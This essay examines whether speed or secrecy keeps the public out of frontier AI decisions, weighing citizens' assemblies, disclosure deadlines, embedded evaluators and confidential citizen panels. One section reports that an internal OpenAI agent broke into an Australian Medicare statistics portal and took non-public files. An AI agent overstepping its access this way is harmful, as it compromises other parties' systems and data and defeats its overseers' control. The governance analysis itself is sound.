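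For countries that do see a stag hunt, Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators inside the companies could provide some of the verification, but a rival government has little reason to trust their findings, because the companies hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has raised a similar concern about evaluators who sign contracts with the companies they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In September California passed laws to set standards for evaluating organisations and create a register of evaluators. The laws may reduce the conflict of interest, but a Californian register would do little to reassure the Chinese government.

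Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Its members couldn't inspect a training run themselves, but they could set the thresholds that evaluators apply, question the evaluators in public and report whether each side was keeping to the limits.

The assembly's independence would be hard to establish. If a lottery matched the world's population, roughly one member in six would live in China and one in 25 in the United States, which the US government might not accept. Members from countries that punish dissent might not feel free to criticise their governments. An assembly with equal numbers from each region would avoid the imbalance between China and the United States but represent humanity less accurately.

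Such an assembly could try to meet a rough diplomatic timetable. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported on 23 November that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked states at the Barbados summit to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year". A citizens' assembly of average length convened that day, with 12 weeks of preparation, would report on 10 January 2028, about seven weeks late. A typical 130-day process would report on 2 April 2027, leaving negotiators more than seven months to use its recommendations. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would be eight times as long by November 2027 as when Guterres spoke.

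## Whether speed or secrecy keeps the public out of each decision

On the actual timelines, a deliberative poll could have finished in time for only two of the 11 decisions in the table below. The last two columns apply the test to a poll with five weeks of preparation and to a typical 130-day process. "Unknown" means the published dates aren't enough to tell.

| Decision | Decision window | Public window | 35-day poll | 130-day process |
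|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan passes its anti-fraud law, July 2024 | At least 16 months | At least 16 months | Within reach | Within reach |
| Harwood approves a data centre, September 2025 | At least 41 to 71 days | 23 days | Secrecy | Probably speed |
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | At least 12 days | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic lets its staff use Mythos Preview, February 2026 | At least 1 day | None | Unknown | Unknown |
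| Anthropic decides against a general release of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | At least 42 days | None | Secrecy | Unknown |
| OpenAI restricts its own work with Astra, August 2026 | A few days | None | Speed | Speed |
| OpenAI starts its largest reinforcement-learning run, August 2026 | Unknown | 10 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI releases Astra after its warning, September 2026 | 28 days | 27 days | Speed | Speed |
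| OpenAI pauses training, September 2026 | At most 5 days | None | Speed | Speed |
| OpenAI restarts training, October 2026 | 11 days | About 6 days | Speed | Speed |
| Anthropic starts its next pretraining run, planned for January 2027 | At least 67 days | At least 67 days | Within reach | Unknown |

The window for releasing Astra starts on the night OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. The company had presumably already planned to release the model, but it did not yet know that the model might be Critical.

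Speed was the obstacle to a poll in four cases, all at OpenAI and all after an incident or a surprising test result. For the longer, 130-day process, five results are unknown because Anthropic and OpenAI have not said when they first foresaw the decisions. Proving that secrecy ruled out this process requires evidence that the company foresaw the decision at least 130 days ahead. Developers rarely publish such evidence, though it exists for GPT-4.

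### Earlier announcements and longer windows

If the deciders had announced each decision on the day they saw it coming, the public window would have been as long as the decision window. Taking three times as long would have left the public window unchanged if they had spent all the extra time before telling anyone. The next table gives the results for a 35-day poll in four of the cases.

| Decision | As it happened | Announced at once | Three times as long, in secret | Three times as long, announced at once |
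|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harwood's approval | Secrecy | Within reach | Secrecy | Within reach |
| General release of Mythos Preview | Secrecy | Within reach | Secrecy | Within reach |
| Astra's release | Speed | Speed | Secrecy | Within reach |
| OpenAI's restart | Speed | Speed | Speed | Speed |

Extra time in secret never lets the public take part in a decision, because people can't use days they don't know about. If OpenAI had taken 84 days over Astra instead of 28 and kept the extra days secret, the public would still have had 27, and secrecy would have replaced speed as the obstacle. An earlier announcement helps only if the decision already takes long enough for the public to deliberate. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra within a day, so announcing them earlier would have given the public at most one more day.

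Even with both changes, the poll would not finish in time for the restart decision, because the poll takes 35 days and three times 11 days is only 33. Longer processes are too slow more often, as a 130-day one probably would have been in Harwood.

In practice, changing one window may change the other. A developer that had to announce its releases months ahead might move faster because its rivals knew its plans. A company that kept a decision secret for three times as long would run a greater risk of a leak.

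### How much of the speed is a choice

The argument that speed keeps the public out is strongest for decisions about incidents, because nobody can discuss an incident before it happens. Short release cycles give it weaker but still substantial support, because a public verdict on one model matters less once its successor is out.

Secrecy matters more for decisions that a company plans, such as the internal use of Mythos Preview, a large training run or Harwood's data centre. The people making these decisions control the timetable, so a short window is partly their own choice. Waiting still has drawbacks, but no outside event, such as a break-in, forces the dates on them.

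### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models and had already failed to get non-public data from an Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response to the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

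| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
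| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 23 September at the earliest | The Prime Minister tells the public | At least 96 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

OpenAI found the breach in August, while reviewing old agent runs after the attack on Hugging Face. It told the agency 29 days later, and the government told the public at least 13 days after that. The date of the public announcement is an estimate based on The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), which puts it less than two weeks before the hearing.

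Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he adds that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. They wrote to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) describes a similar procedure for flaws the company finds in other people's software. The company reports them privately, prefers security inboxes and usually publishes a flaw only if the software's owner agrees. This is reasonable for a flaw that nobody has exploited, but OpenAI's agent had exploited this one, so the agency also had to search for damage.

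Security was a poor reason for the 29-day delay in telling Services Australia about the flaw. Publishing it would have helped attackers, but OpenAI could have warned the agency privately. The agency took the portal offline five days after OpenAI's email, so if OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had reacted as quickly, the portal would have been offline by 17 August.

The government also wanted secrecy. On 18 September, the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so publicity could do less harm, although staff were still checking the logs.

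The decision whether to report the breach did not require a citizens' assembly. The secrecy did more damage to public discussion of other decisions. OpenAI's security team had already recorded the breach by 18 August, when a five-week poll on the conditions for resuming training could have begun. The poll would have ended before the public heard about Medicare, so participants would have lacked an important piece of evidence.

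### What companies need to keep confidential

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Security is the better reason for secrecy, but it is often temporary. For example, a flaw can be published once it is fixed, though a method for building a weapon may stay dangerous permanently.

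Trade secrets are harder to judge because they can also be evidence of risk. A company's method for training models much faster, for example, would interest both its rivals and anyone trying to estimate how dangerous its next model will be. A person familiar with past dealings between developers and evaluators told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions (The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). Secrecy may also be safer, since publishing the method could speed up less careful developers.

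These are reasons to withhold details, but people can start deliberating with much less information. The sentence "we expect to resume training around 1 October" would have been of little use to an attacker or a rival. A date can still be sensitive. News of an unusually capable model might attract thieves, and a data centre developer who announces a site before buying the land may have to pay more for it.

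### Advance notice of kinds of decision

A developer could announce the kinds of decision it expects without naming a model. Every three months, it could publish a list of those expected in the next six months, covering any training run larger than its previous ones, the first staff use of a model in a higher risk tier, and any release at a new capability level. Each foreseeable decision would then first appear three to six months ahead, which is always enough time for a poll or a ten-week citizens' jury, and sometimes enough for a 130-day process. Under the European Code of Practice, companies are already asked to estimate when they will reach a higher risk tier, but the estimate goes to the AI Office rather than the public.

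This would lengthen the public window most for internal use and training launches, where it is now usually zero, but would not lengthen it for incidents. A cautious developer might also list every possible decision, leaving outsiders unable to tell which ones were likely. The list would not oblige the developer to wait for anyone's recommendations.

### Disclosure deadlines

A deadline limits how long a company can stay silent after an event. By 18 September, OpenAI had announced that it aimed to publicly report incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those that needed a minor investigation within 12, according to an Australian ministerial staffer who relied on news reports. If the longer target had applied from 12 August, the Medicare breach would have been public by 28 August, at least 26 days sooner than it was. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready,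 so it partly controls when the reporting period begins.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had alerted New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, which he credited to new real-time monitoring. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI has said it would welcome, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

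No deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened the first 54 days. Finding old incidents is slow and expensive. Around the time of the hearing, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records.

A deadline also comes too late for the public to influence the decision it covers, because people learn of the decision only after the company has acted. It can still give them a chance to influence later decisions, such as when to restart training or how to change the law. Australia's government wants to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. A 130-day process started on the day of the hearing would report on 13 February 2027, possibly early enough to influence the bill.

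### Embedded evaluators since the September pledges

The September pledges to give embedded outside evaluators employee-like access led to negotiations over what the evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

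Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes its terms and those of a narrower arrangement with SecureBio. OpenAI announced arrangements with four organisations on 16 November. The conditions of these arrangements appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and documents that thezvi quotes.

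| Developer | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but not to customer data or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve |
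| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months, within set limits | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| OpenAI | METR | Records and snapshots from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not given |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks, on OpenAI's alignment tests | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

The fourth organisation at OpenAI, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models during training. It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

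Anthropic's arrangement has already produced a report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell how much is missing, but they still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

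OpenAI's terms are narrower. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. If Apollo's team is approached by someone OpenAI has not approved, it must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company under investigation should not decide so much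 about the investigation.

thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's evaluators is checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. A law in Illinois may partly fill that gap. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from January 2028. The developers would still choose and pay the auditors, which can cause conflicts of interest. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with the company, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes.

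Embedded evaluators do not give the public more time to deliberate. They may learn of a decision months ahead, but if they have to keep it confidential, nobody outside can prepare for it. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, its work would end in mid-March 2027, after the winter's decisions had been made. Developers could give the public more notice by letting evaluators announce that a listed kind of decision was coming, without the details. Evaluators could also check that the quarterly lists were complete, which outsiders can't do.

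### Citizen panels bound to confidentiality

A panel of citizens could see the confidential evidence if its members were legally bound to keep it secret. Juries suggest that ordinary people can handle secrets, at least under a judge's supervision. A federal grand jury in the United States has 16 to 23 members, who hear evidence in secret, usually for up to 18 months, and decide whether to bring criminal charges. Court procedures under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 also let trial jurors see classified evidence without a security clearance.

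A developer or regulator could choose such a panel by lottery, train it in advance and convene it when a decision arises. Citizens' juries that met on consecutive days finished within a week in the OECD's data. A trained panel working at that pace could have considered OpenAI's restart within its 11 days, which even a poll could not have done. It would be too slow only for the first hours or days of an incident. The arrangement therefore eases both obstacles for the few people on the panel, but the public window remains zero for everyone else.

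The comparison with juries also has limits. A trial jury deliberates in private, but it usually hears the evidence in open court, where two sides contest it. A grand jury normally hears only the prosecutor's side, and critics say it rarely refuses to charge anyone. A panel that heard only the developer's staff would have the same weakness. Embedded evaluators could present the opposing case if the developer could not remove them for doing so.

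Each new member also raises the risk of leaks, which is one of Xiyue's reasons for having specialists diagnose incidents. A panel could often decide without the technical details, but commercial information would need separate rules. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so the rules would have to bar panel members who knew of a coming delay from trading them.

A court can punish a juror who reveals secrets, but a developer would have to rely on a contract with panel members. That contract might keep a member from reporting an alarming discovery, so members would need a protected way to warn a regulator, like the one California's SB 53 gives some employees. They would also need a guarantee that the developer would publish their recommendations and reasons soon after it acted. Other people could then judge the panel's work, but too late to change that decision.
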